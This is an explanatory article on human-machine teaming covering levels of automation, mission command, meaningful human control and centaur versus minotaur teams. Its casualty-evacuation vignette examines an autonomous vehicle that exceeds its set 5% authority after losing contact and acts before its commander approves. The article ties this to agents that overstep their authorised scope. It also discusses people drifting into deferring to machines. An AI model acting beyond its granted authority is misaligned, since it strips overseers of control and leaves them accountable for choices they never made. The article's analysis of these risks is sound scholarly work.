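# Human-Machine Teaming: Sharing Command and Work with Autonomous Systems, and the Risks of Depending on Them

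## What human-machine teaming is and what it departs from

In human-machine teaming, people and machines work toward a shared goal, and each depends on and adjusts to what the other does. A person usually leads, giving the machine a goal and limits instead of ordering or approving every step. Researchers have discussed the idea since at least the 1990s, largely for military systems, and people now also apply it to hospitals, transport and office work. Teaming departs from hierarchical control, an older arrangement in which a person assigns or approves a machine's actions, watches them and can override them.

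In the simplest case of using a robot to search a damaged building, an operator stands outside and steers it by remote control. She watches its camera feed, chooses every turn and decides whether the shape under a slab is a person or a coat. The robot acts only on her commands, so it stops when concrete blocks the radio signal.

If the robot has software that can plan a route, the operator marks rooms on a floor plan and the robot drives to them. She now supervises the robot instead of driving it. She follows its progress on a screen, approves certain steps, such as pushing open a jammed door, and takes the controls when it gets stuck.

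A search leader who treats the robot as a partner instead briefs it to look for survivors on the second floor, keep off the east stairs and return within forty minutes. The robot chooses the order of the rooms. When it meets a blocked corridor, it finds another way round and reports that three rooms remain unsearched, so the leader sends a dog team toward them. When the dog handler hears tapping, the leader tells the robot, which leaves its route and brings a thermal camera to the wall. The leader needs the robot's reports to decide where to send people, and the robot depends on the leader for information it can't gather itself, such as the location of a cracked staircase that an engineer spotted from the street.

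*Leveraging Human–Machine Teaming* (Kaushal, Lynch and colleagues, 2024), a policy guide from two defence and security think tanks, treats this two-way influence as the defining feature of a team, in which a feedback loop between person and machine changes the behaviour of both. The guide contrasts teaming with the use of artillery, where a gunner can predict what the gun will do, barring accidents, and the gun produces no information or behaviour of its own that the gunner must allow for. It also distinguishes teaming from full autonomy, in which people design and start a system but take no further part in its decisions.

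### Automation, autonomy and supervision

Automation is the use of a machine for a function that a person would otherwise perform. An autonomous system is a machine that chooses its own actions within a given task and limits, without a person directing each step. The limits belong in the definition, though some writers omit them. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, describes autonomy as a higher level of automation, marked by self-determination and operation without human intervention. American defence officials have used a more modest definition, dating from 2012 and repeated in *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (Bornstein, 2015), under which an autonomous function is "self-governing" only within specified boundaries. The Federation of American Scientists' *Greater Autonomy for Unmanned Military Systems Urged* stressed to lay readers that the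 term referred to automating a particular function within programmed limits, not to uncontrolled action by computers.

*Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a National Academies expert committee's report on research needs for the US military, gives the most useful account of autonomy. It attaches autonomy to particular actions and asks whom the agent is autonomous from and what it is autonomous to do. A soldier who may take an action only when ordered has low autonomy for that action, however capable he is. A spacecraft that detects a fault and puts itself into safe mode has high autonomy for protecting itself, even though it isn't very intelligent.

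Engineers call the technical form of hierarchical control "supervisory control". Roethlisberger and Dickson used the phrase in 1934, before computers, for the division of functions among workers in a production team. In the version engineers set out in the 1970s, the person decides the overall goals, handles the high-level tasks, and monitors the system to diagnose difficulties and intervene when something goes wrong.

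On that description, a supervisor also sets goals and leaves steps to the machine, so supervision differs less from teaming than advocates of teaming sometimes suggest. Once the goal is set, a supervisor watches for abnormal behaviour and corrects it, and the adjustment is mostly one-way. In a team, the machine also has to take account of what the person is doing and needs, and the person plans around what the machine reports. Teaming keeps a human leader with the power to stop the machine, but the leader approves fewer steps and relies on command by intent, which means stating a purpose and bounds and leaving the method open.

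Some researchers use "human-autonomy teaming" or "human-AI teaming" to mean much the same thing as human-machine teaming. Kaushal and colleagues use "human-machine collaboration" only for thinking tasks such as decision-making, and "teaming" for a wider range of work in physical spaces, whereas Chen and colleagues use "collaboration" for a looser partnership than a team.

### The loop and the levels of automation

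People who write about control of machines often describe the human as in, on or out of "the loop", the repeating cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. A person in the loop has to act before the machine can proceed, as when the operator approves the opening of the jammed door. A person on the loop watches the machine proceed and can step in. "Out of the loop" can mean either that the design gives the person no part in the decision or that someone who is nominally supervising no longer knows what is going on. The National Academies use the phrase in the second sense, for the poor performance that follows when people working with automation have a weak grasp of the situation. This can happen even when the design puts a person on the loop.

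In 1978, the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed a finer ranking, a scale of levels of automation. Each level is defined by how much of a task the machine does and how much say the person keeps. The scale usually has ten levels.

| Step | What the machine does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help; the person decides and does everything |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
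| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it chooses to |
| 10 | Decides and does everything, ignoring the person |

The person is in the loop up to step 5. Step 6 is the clearest case of a person on the loop, because the machine acts unless the person objects. From step 7 onward, the person learns of an action only afterwards, if at all, and can at best correct its consequences or stop the next one.

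A single number hides a good deal, because most tasks have parts. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, split the work into four stages:

- acquiring information;
- analysing it;
- deciding what to do;
- carrying out the decision.

Each stage can have its own level of automation. A search robot might sweep its sensors by itself (acquisition), flag warm shapes for the operator to check (analysis), leave the choice of the next room to her (decision) and then drive there unaided (execution). A single label such as "level 5" or "level 7" would describe only one of its four stages. The model was meant to give designers an objective basis for choosing which functions to automate, and how far.

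In the Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a task force advising the US Secretary of Defense reviewed many department-funded studies of "levels of autonomy" and found them counter-productive. The task force argued that the studies drew attention to the computer, when results come from the collaboration between the computer and its operator. The studies also implied that intelligence comes in discrete levels and that a vehicle can operate at one level for a whole mission. A Defense Science Board briefing recommended abandoning efforts to define the levels. The board instead wanted designers to state which mental functions fall to the person and which to the computer, and to accept that the answer may change with the phase of the mission and the rank of the person involved.

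Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) argued in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* that levels of autonomy are an insufficient model for designing human-machine teams, largely because they take too little account of interdependence, the relationships by which partners manage what each needs from the other. For example, suppose two search robots both act first and then always inform the operator, which puts both at step 7 of the scale. One sends the words "room clear". The other sends a map of the floor it covered, with the corner behind a fallen cabinet marked as unseen. The map lets the operator work with the second robot in a way she cannot with the first, but the scale does not capture this difference.

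The human-factors researchers David Kaber and Mica Endsley have defended the levels, and the National Academies set out their case. The scales give a definite meaning to the vague word "semi-autonomous". They let experimenters vary the division of work systematically and measure the effect on people's workload and awareness. They also allow a system to move between levels as conditions change. And anyone who builds a machine has to decide who approves what, even without using a scale.

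That last argument is hard to refute. The claim about measurement is weaker than it looks, because the measurements came largely from simulated tasks. In a reply to Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agreed that models built on human information processing may fail to describe how operators behave in complex systems, and wrote of a "frustrating discrepancy" between prediction and real life. Parasuraman and colleagues themselves warned that automation changes human activity as well as replacing it. The scale is still useful for describing who decides and who acts, but designers have to find out elsewhere what the person and the machine must communicate to each other.

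### What makes joint work teamwork

Two people carrying a stretcher are a team because they share a goal, the work depends on both of them, and they intend to do it together. Human teams also tend to have a common identity and some loyalty to the group, which paying a shop assistant does not require. People can affect one another's work without being a team. Chess opponents depend on each other's every move but want opposite results, and drivers at a busy junction give way to one another but are going to different places.

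The National Academies adopted a definition of a human-AI team as at least one human and at least one AI system that must work together and coordinate for the task to succeed. The definition leaves out intention. On its own it would cover a lot of ordinary software, so the committee also required that a machine teammate be capable of interdependence and have a degree of autonomy in carrying out its part. An infantry soldier may rely heavily on a gun, a helmet and a map, but none of them is a teammate. By the committee's account, subordinates who each report separately to a superior and receive separate orders are not a team either. This is because of how their work is organized, and a machine that only reports upward and waits for orders is not a teammate for the same reason.

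Present-day autonomous systems meet several of these conditions. They can hold a distinct role and act without step-by-step direction. A person and a machine can also depend on each other, as with the search robot, because this dependence comes from the work and doesn't require the machine to have any particular inner life.

It is less clear whether the robot shares the team's goal. Designers can encode an objective, and a robot can select actions that serve it, but that objective may include only the part of the goal that someone managed to specify. The leader wants to get survivors out alive, while the robot has an instruction to cover rooms and report heat. This difference is hard to notice as long as following the instruction also helps the rescue.

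Intention is the disputed condition. If intending to work together means having motives and a commitment to one's partners, probably no current machine qualifies. Some researchers require roughly this. Kenneth Forbus, for example, argued in 2016 that an AI system has to develop as a social organism, with its own needs and drives, before it can work effectively with people. If intention instead means planning one's actions around a partner's and changing them when the partner's situation changes, a machine can partly meet the condition, and observers can check whether it does. The National Academies committee took this second approach, asking what each team member must do, know and contribute, whether human or machine. To adapt to each other in this way, each side must be able to see what the other is doing, predict what it will do next and influence it. Researchers call these requirements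 observability, predictability and directability.

The response to the collapse of a block of flats at Surfside, Florida, in 2021 shows why the committee preferred to look at functions. Soldiers, police, search dogs and uncrewed aircraft all contributed to the same search, although people had to process the aircraft's data by hand after each flight. Nobody expects a dog to look for survivors the way a person does, and the committee concluded that a machine, too, can belong to a team without imitating a human member.

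Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist, rejects the teammate metaphor. He wrote in 2021 that designers may be unable to deliver the appealing idea of a perfect teammate or sidekick, and that users will then feel misled. He prefers "supertools", "tele-bots" or "active appliances", names that present the machine as serving human goals under a person's control. The committee granted that the AI systems of its day fell "substantially short" of what an effective teammate must do, but kept the term as a standard to build toward. It added that the need for coordination grows as machines become more capable, that armed forces have long worked with animals, and that calling something a team does not make its members equal in authority or responsibility.

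The argument from animals proves less than the committee wanted, because a dog has a bond with its handler and some stake in pleasing him, and it is doubtful that a machine has either. A careful definition also doesn't answer Shneiderman's worry about what ordinary users will expect when they hear the word "teammate", which has to be tested by experiment. The committee reports general agreement in the research literature that a human should lead, both because people carry the legal and moral responsibility and because they perform better when they stay engaged. Philosophers use the term "responsibility gap" for the separate problem of whether a leader can fairly be held responsible for choices that a machine made on its own.

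### Why leaders turned to the model

Step-by-step control fails under fairly ordinary conditions. The Defense Science Board's *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016) listed six in which autonomous functions are useful: decisions that must be made quickly, data too varied or plentiful for people to read, intermittent communications, complex coordination, danger to people, and missions that outlast human endurance. Intermittent communications are the clearest example, because a robot that must wait for approval is useless behind a thick wall, while one that has a goal and limits can keep working until the signal returns.

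Another reason for teaming is that one operator can steer only one robot, or supervise a few if they do not all need attention at once. Kaushal and colleagues expect AI to ease this limit on how many units one leader can direct, much as automation already does in air and missile defence, and to let smaller staffs control more equipment. They caution that machines need repair and supply, so fewer operators may not mean fewer people overall.

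These are advisers' arguments about what teaming should make possible. The National Academies committee was more guarded about its actual benefits. It judged that a human-AI team will beat either partner working alone, as people commonly assume, only if the people can understand and predict the machine, trust it to the right degree, make accurate decisions from what it gives them, and control it in time.

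Since 2025, language-model agents have extended human-machine teaming from robots and aircraft to office work. An agent is a program built around a large language model, the technology behind chatbots. It takes an assignment in ordinary language, breaks it into steps, works through them with tools such as a browser, a spreadsheet or a code editor, and returns a result. An accountant who asks an agent to reconcile a month's invoices, forbids it to contact suppliers and answers its question about a duplicate entry is in much the same position as the search leader. Radio links hardly matter to her, but scale does, because she can start several agents at once and cannot follow all their work. Research on teaming developed in other settings. Chen and colleagues concentrated their survey on defence, healthcare and robotics, and they note that most of the 76 studies in an earlier review of human-autonomy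 teaming took place in laboratories, with limited application to real work.

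## How command by intent differs from step-by-step control

An accountant commands an agent when she lets it reconcile her invoices within set limits, but she would be controlling it if she approved every matched invoice. Armed forces have long distinguished command from control because a general can't direct every platoon, and most of the detailed thinking about leading autonomous systems by intent draws on military practice.

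The Australian Defence Force lists five elements of command: responsibility, authority, accountability, decision-making and leadership. Control is a narrower authority over part of what subordinates do, used to get orders carried out. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) assigns leadership tasks to command and execution to control. A ship's captain who sleeps while another officer steers has handed over control, but still commands the ship and is accountable if it runs aground.

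### Mission command

Mission command is a military practice in which a leader states the purpose and limits of a task and leaves the method to subordinates. It goes back about 150 years to the Prussian army, and its German name, *Auftragstaktik*, means mission-type tactics. NATO has adopted it as its command philosophy. The armed forces of the United States, Britain, Australia, New Zealand and Canada also say they follow it, although the military scholars Sjøgren and Nilsson describe considerable differences in how Western forces apply it.

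In 2006 the command researchers Alberts and Hayes described four functions that a commander performs, whatever the style of command. The leader of the building search, who briefed a robot instead of steering it, performed all four:

- Establishing intent: the leader wanted survivors found on the second floor.
- Determining roles, responsibilities and relationships: the robot searched rooms, the dog team followed up, and the leader decided where people went.
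- Establishing rules and constraints: the robot had to keep off the east stairs and return within forty minutes.
- Monitoring and assessing the situation and progress: the robot's report of three unsearched rooms led the leader to send the dog team.

The Australian Defence Force holds that mission command is impossible without a commander's intent, a short statement of an operation's purpose, method and desired end state. The method is only a broad approach, such as moving under cover instead of racing across open ground. Subordinates still choose their route, in keeping with the force's rule for mission orders, "what not how", although the word "method" can suggest otherwise.

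Subordinates also have a duty of "disciplined initiative". When they see that the plan no longer serves its purpose, they should act to achieve that purpose without waiting for orders, while staying within the commander's intent. This makes mission command fast, but a subordinate who misreads the intent can take the wrong action.

A commander who leads by intent still monitors the work after giving an order, but mainly for signs that the intent no longer fits the situation and must be changed, rather than for actions to correct, as a supervisor would.

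### Meaningful human control and the case for replacing it

The phrase "meaningful human control" arose from a fear that autonomous weapons might roam a wide area for long periods with no human supervisor to turn to. It stands for the requirement that a person understand a system's actions well enough, and in time, to intervene. Governments have never settled on a definition, and the United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons now speaks of "context-appropriate human judgement and control" instead. Drawing on earlier reviews by Ekelhof and Eklund, Hepworth and colleagues set out four elements that the existing definitions share:

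- Operators have enough training and experience to make informed decisions, and the system gives them clear and reliable information.
- A person can adjust the system, switch it off or stop it from engaging a target, and has time to understand what is happening before doing so.
- Designers have built and tested the system so that it behaves predictably and reliably.
- An accountability framework covers the system's whole life, from first concept to retirement.

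Hepworth and colleagues regard this as supervision, even though it doesn't require remote steering. They find it paradoxical to field autonomous systems and then hold them back so that a person can keep up. They propose "meaningful human command" instead, in which a person sets the intent and bounds and answers for the result, while the machine decides how to act within them.

Hepworth and colleagues argue that a constant link to an operator gives an enemy something to jam, and that a force that waits for human approval loses time to an opponent that doesn't. They also argue that control puts responsibility in the wrong place. Armed forces already assign responsibility through a chain of command, and Hepworth and colleagues would place accountability with the unit instead of basing it on one operator's ability to hit a switch.

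The argument from communications is the strongest one for command by intent, and it holds even where no enemy is jamming the signal. Speed counts both for and against command by intent, because a machine that acts too fast for a person to check also acts too fast for a person to notice that it has misread the intent.

Hepworth and colleagues keep much of meaningful human control in their proposal, including trained commanders, certified bounds on what the machine may do, extensive testing and clear accountability. They give up only the assurance that a person can step in while the machine is acting. Instead, they want designers and military users to shape the machine's decisions beforehand, through constraints and preferences that reflect the ethical, legal and doctrinal factors a human commander would weigh. They call this "human command, AI-supported control". The two camps therefore disagree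 less than their slogans suggest, and their dispute is over what should replace a person's veto when nobody can use it.

The philosopher Kate Devitt, who introduced the phrase "meaningful human command" in 2023, proposed advance control directives, modelled on the documents in which patients record what doctors should do if they can no longer speak for themselves. A commander would specify well-bounded actions for a range of scenarios before the machine set out. Hepworth and colleagues rely more on the machine's ability to work from a general intent. They even allow a machine to split its mission into parts and delegate those parts to other machines, which would put more steps between the commander's words and the machine that finally acts on them.

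### Which principles a machine can meet

In 2020 R. J. Bunker, writing for the Association of the United States Army, assessed whether armed robots could meet the expectations Western armies have of people who work under mission command. Hepworth and colleagues took six principles that recur across several armies' doctrines and revised his conclusions.

| Principle | What it asks of a subordinate | Bunker | Hepworth and colleagues |
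|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual trust | Share confidence with the commander, in both directions | No | No |
| Shared understanding | Grasp the problem, the setting and the risks as the commander does | Yes and no | Yes, in a functional sense |
| Commander's intent | Work toward the stated purpose and end state | Yes and no | Yes |
| Mission orders | Work from orders that set the result and not the steps | Yes and no | Yes |
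| Disciplined initiative | Act unprompted within the intent | Yes and no | Yes, within set bounds |
| Risk acceptance | Weigh risks and take them deliberately | Yes | Yes |

Hepworth and colleagues changed all four of Bunker's mixed answers to yes, but their support for the change is weak. They cite recent advances in AI but rely heavily on a fictional mission of their own, in which an invented vehicle meets each of the principles concerned.

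They conclude that humans and machines can share an understanding of a mission, but only by changing what "understanding" means. They accept that a machine can't understand a mission as a person does, and claim only that it can hold a working model of the objectives, constraints and intent. They also report that researchers have so far measured shared understanding only from the human side, by questionnaire, and that nobody has measured or even properly defined the machine's half. An army could therefore certify that a vehicle completed its test missions, but it would have no accepted way to check whether the vehicle's model matched the commander's intent.

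A more practical difficulty is that someone has to put intent and orders into a form that a machine can process. Hepworth and colleagues point to Onto4MAT, a formal vocabulary that represents roles, constraints, effects and the reasons for decisions, as one possible way to do this. Simple tasks are easy to translate, but a broad mission carries implied duties that a commander would never think to state. A formal vocabulary helps with those duties only if someone has thought to include them.

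The agreed conclusion that machines can accept risk deserves more suspicion than it gets, because it rests largely on their skill at estimating risk. Accepting a risk is different, and is usually done by someone who will bear the consequences or answer for them. A vehicle that calculates a 10% chance of breaking down has estimated that risk but not accepted it, and if it is carrying a patient, the patient faces most of the danger.

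Mutual trust is the one principle of command by intent that everyone agrees machines can't meet. The Australian Defence Force describes it as the result of confidence shared across an organisation and based on competence at the task. A commander gives latitude to subordinates who have proved themselves, and subordinates take bolder decisions when they trust the commander. A machine can't return that trust, so the relationship depends on the commander's confidence that it will perform reliably within known bounds. Hepworth and colleagues think this one-sided confidence can be enough, provided that the machine stays reliable and people maintain oversight. The need for oversight is hard to reconcile with the communications argument, because a commander most needs to rely on a machine when the link is down and oversight has lapsed.

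### A casualty evacuation, and a limit that gave way

In the fictional mission, a loitering munition (a weapon that circles over an area before striking) hits an armoured vehicle and leaves a soldier unconscious and needing urgent surgery. Enemy air defences rule out air evacuation, and a conventional ground evacuation would take more soldiers out of the fight. The commander turns to an uncrewed ground vehicle that the army has trained, tested and certified for such missions.

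The commander gives a spoken order in ordinary language, and the vehicle replies with three possible routes. The first crosses open ground and is the fastest, but it is also where the enemy is most likely to see the vehicle. The second runs off-road under trees, with a moderate risk of detection and a chance that debris will block the way. The third is well hidden but steep and slow, and it uses a lot of energy. For each route, the vehicle estimates the journey time, energy use and the probabilities of detection and mechanical failure.

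After trying out some of the trade-offs, the commander chooses the route under the trees and tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed. The vehicle must report at once if its exposure to detection rises above normal limits. If a detour from the planned route adds more than 5% to the expected travel time, it must notify the commander and recommend what to do. The vehicle repeats the mission, the route and the main constraints back to the commander, as a soldier would, and sets off.

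The track is drier than expected and the vehicle raises more dust. It slows down to stay hidden, which adds 2–3% to the travel time, and reports this in a short message. The commander agrees that this fits the intent. Then a fallen tree blocks the way. The detour would add 7%, so the vehicle reports the delay, a higher risk of mechanical trouble and the fact that the casualty is stable. That message doesn't get through, so the vehicle sends another saying that it is in a communications dead zone and is taking the detour immediately to make up time. Partway round, it receives the commander's approval, and it then delivers the soldier to the field hospital.

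On a planned 40-minute journey, the limit would allow two extra minutes, and the detour would add two minutes and 48 seconds. The earlier slowdown would already have added 48 to 72 seconds. Hepworth and colleagues don't say whether the detour's 7% includes it. If it doesn't, the whole delay is 9–10%, or about twice the limit. A commander who sets a percentage has to say whether it applies to each deviation or to all of them together, because a machine can keep every deviation under the limit and still arrive very late.

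A larger omission is that the order required the vehicle to notify the commander and recommend a course but never specified whether it had to wait for an answer. The paper treats 5% as the limit of the vehicle's authority and describes the detour as originally unapproved. When the radio failed, the vehicle went from seeking approval to acting first and informing the commander afterwards, which is a substantial increase on the scale of levels of automation. The commander didn't order this change. If anyone authorised it, the designers did, when they decided what the vehicle should do after a failed message.

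Suppose the vehicle had broken an axle on the detour, a danger it had reported, and the soldier had died among the trees. The commander would have had the original order, the vehicle's repetition of it, a warning that arrived too late and a log of the journey, all of which would help an investigator. But the commander would still have had to answer for the detour without having decided on it, since accountability is part of command. The late approval also gave the commander little control, because refusing it would have meant stopping or turning back a vehicle with a badly wounded man aboard and losing more time. The paper presents the detour as the sort of judgement an army would expect from a human subordinate. Had the soldier died, the same detour would have looked like a machine ignoring its orders, even though the vehicle would have acted on the same information.

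So the 5% was a limit only while the radio worked. Once the link failed, the vehicle itself weighed that figure against the rest of the intent. Hepworth and colleagues call this a "failsafe-mode action at a higher level of autonomy". This reverses the usual engineering sense of fail-safe, in which a system that detects a fault does something more cautious. The behaviour is also a benign version of a recurring problem with capable agents, which sometimes exceed their authorised scope in pursuit of a goal.

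Still, a rigid limit might have been worse, because it would have left the soldier waiting behind a fallen tree, out of contact with everyone who could help, for the sake of 48 seconds. A good human driver would probably have gone round, and mission command exists so that subordinates can make such choices. The order was more at fault than the detour. The commander could have allowed a maximum of 10% if the vehicle couldn't make contact, or told it to return to the last place where the radio worked. Devitt's advance directives are meant for this kind of case.

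The right rule depends on how much harm waiting would do and whether anyone could undo the action. Suppose the accountant tells her agent to ask about any discrepancy above $500, then boards a long flight. If the agent finds a $700 discrepancy, it can wait until she lands, because a day's delay does little harm and a wrong payment may be hard to recover. She should therefore make $500 a firm limit. The commander had more reason to allow some flexibility in the 5%, but should have decided how much instead of leaving that to the vehicle.

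The vignette illustrates its idea in enough detail to expose a weakness, but it can't prove that the idea works. The same people wrote the commander's intent and the vehicle's correct reading of it. They also decided that the casualty would remain stable and that the detour would be passable. A real vehicle might mistake a bush for a fallen trunk, or underestimate the delay and never send a message.

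### Teammate or tool

Ben Shneiderman has complained that the word "teammate" will mislead users. He also gave a more serious warning that the metaphor could lead people to lose control of AI systems, as Gao, Xu and colleagues report in *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)* (2025). Hepworth and colleagues, who favour treating machines as teammates, give an example of how this might begin. They imagine a supply vehicle, attached to an infantry platoon, that keeps following the platoon sergeant because of a quirk in how its software weights familiar data. Soldiers could easily take this for affection and start treating the vehicle like the platoon's dog. People who believe a machine is loyal may give it the latitude they would give a loyal subordinate.

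Shneiderman rejects the assumption, built into the one-dimensional scales, that more automation must mean less human control. He plots the two on separate axes, so a design can score high on both. A modern camera, for instance, can set focus and exposure by itself and still let the photographer frame the picture and override any setting. But the photographer is holding the camera, while human control of the evacuation vehicle depended on a signal. The vehicle was highly automated and, for most of the trip, also under effective human control, until it lost the signal.

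In 2024, Xu and Gao accepted the idea of AI teammates on condition that humans keep the lead. Gao and colleagues develop this condition, arguing that even the most advanced agents, which can adjust operational goals as they go, should not have final decision-making authority. They say human operators should keep the power to define fundamental goals and make critical decisions, but it is unclear which decisions are critical. The commander in the vignette had made the fundamental choices, to evacuate the soldier and to put concealment before speed. If choosing a detour with a dying soldier aboard also counts as critical, the vehicle broke Xu and Gao's rule. If it doesn't, the rule allows a machine to make decisions on which a life may depend. Applying the rule would require something like the commander's limits, with a provision for lost contact.

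Writers also disagree about whether present machines deserve to be called teammates. Rickli, Mantellassi and Ladetto (2024), in *What, Why and When*, place human-machine relations on a continuum from tool through collaboration to team. They complain that military writers use "team" for almost any pairing of a person with a clever machine. Britain's Ministry of Defence, for example, described human-machine teaming as the effective integration of humans, AI and robotics into warfighting systems. A soldier who flies a drone with image-recognition software and passes the targets to an artillery unit would fit that description, although the software shares no awareness of the situation and takes no part in dividing up the work.

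Rickli and colleagues place Project Maven, a US military program that identifies objects in surveillance footage, between tool and collaboration. They consider the "loyal wingman", an uncrewed aircraft that flies alongside a piloted one, closer to a team but still short of it. Their standard is demanding because they treat teaming as a social activity and expect a true teammate to have some social ability. A human-factors expert they interviewed doubted that machines should be measured against human teams. For leading a machine by intent, the expert's view is more convincing. The commander needed the vehicle to report, adapt and respect limits, and a closer social relationship would not have helped when the radio failed.

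### Centaurs and minotaurs

All of these writers assume that a human leads, or ought to. The best-known image of this arrangement is the defence analyst Paul Scharre's "centaur warfighting", named after the mythical creature with a human head and torso on a horse's body. The human directs, and the machines contribute speed, sensors and strength. His model case is a radar-guided gun that the US military uses against incoming rockets and mortar shells. The gun can engage targets unaided, but doctrine requires a person to authorise each engagement, to reduce the risk of hitting friendly forces.

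The philosophers Sparrow and Henschke (2023), in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, argue that in many future teams the machine will direct and people will do the physical work. They call these minotaur teams, after the monster with a bull's head on a man's body. They reason that AI has advanced faster at planning and analysis than robots have at walking over mud, clearing a building or loading a gun, so it is often easier to replace the person who makes the decisions than the person who does the physical work.

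Software already directs some civilian workers. In Amazon's warehouses, it assigns goods to shelves and directs workers through handheld devices to the items they need to fetch. The workers couldn't find the goods without it, because nothing has a fixed place. Long-haul truck drivers increasingly follow routes assigned by logistics software, while sensors monitor their speed and driving and may trigger automatic penalties. These examples show that machine direction is workable and profitable in settings that companies have arranged around the software. They are weaker evidence that it would work in combat, where an enemy is trying to disrupt those arrangements.

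Sparrow and Henschke are more persuasive about how a centaur can turn into a minotaur without anyone deciding that it should. An army issues a headset that suggests targets. The suggestions are usually right, and they draw on sensors that the soldier can't see. A soldier who overrules them puts comrades at risk, so fewer soldiers do, and in time they treat the suggestions as orders. By this reasoning, even Scharre's gun may be a minotaur, since the person who authorises each engagement rarely contradicts the machine. Thom Hawkins, a US Army project officer, argued in an essay for the Modern War Institute that people defer to a machine because it seems to have expertise, and that the person paired with it rarely knows enough to audit its output.

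The same drift is possible in the evacuation story. The commander chose among three routes, but the vehicle had drawn up all three and calculated all their probabilities. If it had left out a fourth, the commander would have had no easy way of knowing. A leader who sets the purpose can still end up choosing only from options a subordinate has drawn up. Human staff officers have the same power over generals, though a general can question them about what they omitted.

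Sparrow and Henschke see possible benefits in minotaurs as well as dangers. A machine that sees the whole battlefield might prevent friendly fire and keep more soldiers alive, and commanders have a duty to do both. The Kantian objection is that a machine can't respect people as ends in themselves, so it would be using them merely as means. A republican objection, in the philosophical sense, is that people subject to a power that can't give them reasons are not free. Sparrow and Henschke find merit in both objections but note that human generals already send soldiers to their deaths, and that soldiers are already subject to the arbitrary power of superiors. They don't resolve the clash between moral intuitions about dignity and about consequences.

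They also concede that the contrast is overdrawn. A squad that takes directions from an AI looks like a minotaur, but if a human officer commands the AI, the larger unit looks like a centaur. It is therefore more useful to ask which decisions a person still makes in a given team, and at what level. In *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, a US Army War College podcast with Lushenko, Sparrow and Henschke, Sparrow argued that humans must make the morally fraught decisions, even if machines carry them out, and that an instruction as broad as "win this war" leaves too much to the machine. Command by intent needs a limit on how broad the purpose can be, because a broader purpose gives the machine more of the commander's own work.

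Experiments can partly show whether people would accept direction from machines. In *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets’ Attitudes About Future War*, Lushenko and Sparrow (2024) tested the common assumption that junior personnel will readily trust AI in future wars. They compared cadets' attitudes toward different forms of teaming, including centaur teams, in which humans direct machines, and minotaur teams, in which machines direct humans. Cadets were more willing to deploy in centaur teams. Lushenko, a US Army officer and War College instructor, also concluded on the podcast that cadets could be trained to trust and support minotaur warfare about as much as they already trusted AI used for strategic decisions.

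The two findings are compatible and suggest that the preference for human direction is real, but that training could remove it. Experience alone doesn't seem to produce enthusiasm. *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024), a separate survey, found that serving personnel questioned the merits of human-machine teaming in a hypothetical war with a near-equal adversary. Their trust depended on the machine's technical specifications, its perceived effectiveness and regulatory oversight. Lushenko added on the podcast that senior officers had learned to support capabilities they don't trust, because the leadership considers those capabilities essential.

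These studies record attitudes toward imagined wars. They don't show how a cadet would respond to a machine's order under fire, and they can't show whether cadets should obey the machine. Henschke made that distinction on the podcast, and Sparrow warned against deferring to people who grew up with digital technology, since familiarity can also make them less critical of it. An army could train cadets to accept direction from a machine long before it had good evidence that they should.

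## How interdependence arises and what each partner needs

The evacuation order left open what the vehicle should do if the commander didn't answer its report. Designers are more likely to find such gaps in advance if they know how partners come to need things from each other. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) gives the fullest account of this. Coactive design is a method for building machines around interdependence, developed by a group led from the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC) in Florida.

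### From lacking a capacity to relying on a partner

Johnson and colleagues begin with capacity, which they define as all the knowledge, skills, abilities and resources a person or machine needs to do an activity competently alone. A robot that fetches a can of soda has to find the refrigerator, open it and recognise the right can, and it needs enough battery for the trip.

Dependence is the lack of a required capacity in a given context. The soda robot may be independent if its owner is in no hurry, but dependent if she wants the can within 30 seconds and it drives too slowly. Dependence in this sense involves only one party and exists even if nobody is around to help.

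Interdependence is the set of complementary relationships that partners use to manage their dependencies while working together. For example, a railway engine supplies the pull, a cargo car supplies the space, and the coupling between them has to fit both. They are interdependent only because someone wants to move cargo, since the engine can run without the car.

A remedy for one dependency often creates another. A guide dog helps a blind person who can't see the way ahead, but the dog doesn't know where its owner wants to go, so the owner has to direct it. This second dependency exists only because the owner uses the dog. Similarly, in the evacuation, the vehicle made up for a shortage of soldiers and its reports made up for the commander's absence, but the reports then depended on a radio link. A fault can also spread from one part of a team to another through a long chain of such dependencies.

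Johnson and colleagues call a dependency hard if the joint work can't succeed without help, and soft if help would only make the work faster, better or more robust. Soft dependencies account for much of what teammates do for one another, such as saying they are running late, warning someone about a step or mentioning that it has started to rain. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the handling of soft dependencies often separates great teams from good ones, though they offer this as an observation, not a measured result.

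The terms don't quite fit together. If dependence means lacking a required capacity, a soft dependency isn't really a dependence, because the partner could have managed alone. The distinction is still useful in practice, because a designer who looks only for what a machine can't do will overlook help that would make it more reliable at what it can do.

### What partners must see, foresee and influence

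A dependency between partners creates specific needs. In 2001, for example, the roboticist T. W. Fong described a robot that could avoid obstacles but sometimes misjudged whether it could drive through one. When it was unsure, it sent a picture and a yes-or-no question to a person's handheld device.

Johnson and colleagues derive three requirements from this arrangement. Observability means that the person can see the obstacle. Directability means that the person's answer changes what the robot does. Predictability means that the person can count on the robot to ask before going ahead. If nobody answered in time, the robot decided for itself, so Fong had settled in advance the case that the evacuation order left open.

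A 2007 field study by Stubbs, Hinds and Wettergreen shows what happens when these things are missing. A team of scientists worked with a robot in a desert but couldn't watch it carry out their commands. They lacked the context to sort out problems and were often unsure why the robot had made a decision. Only the robot could take some actions, so the scientists couldn't overrule it.

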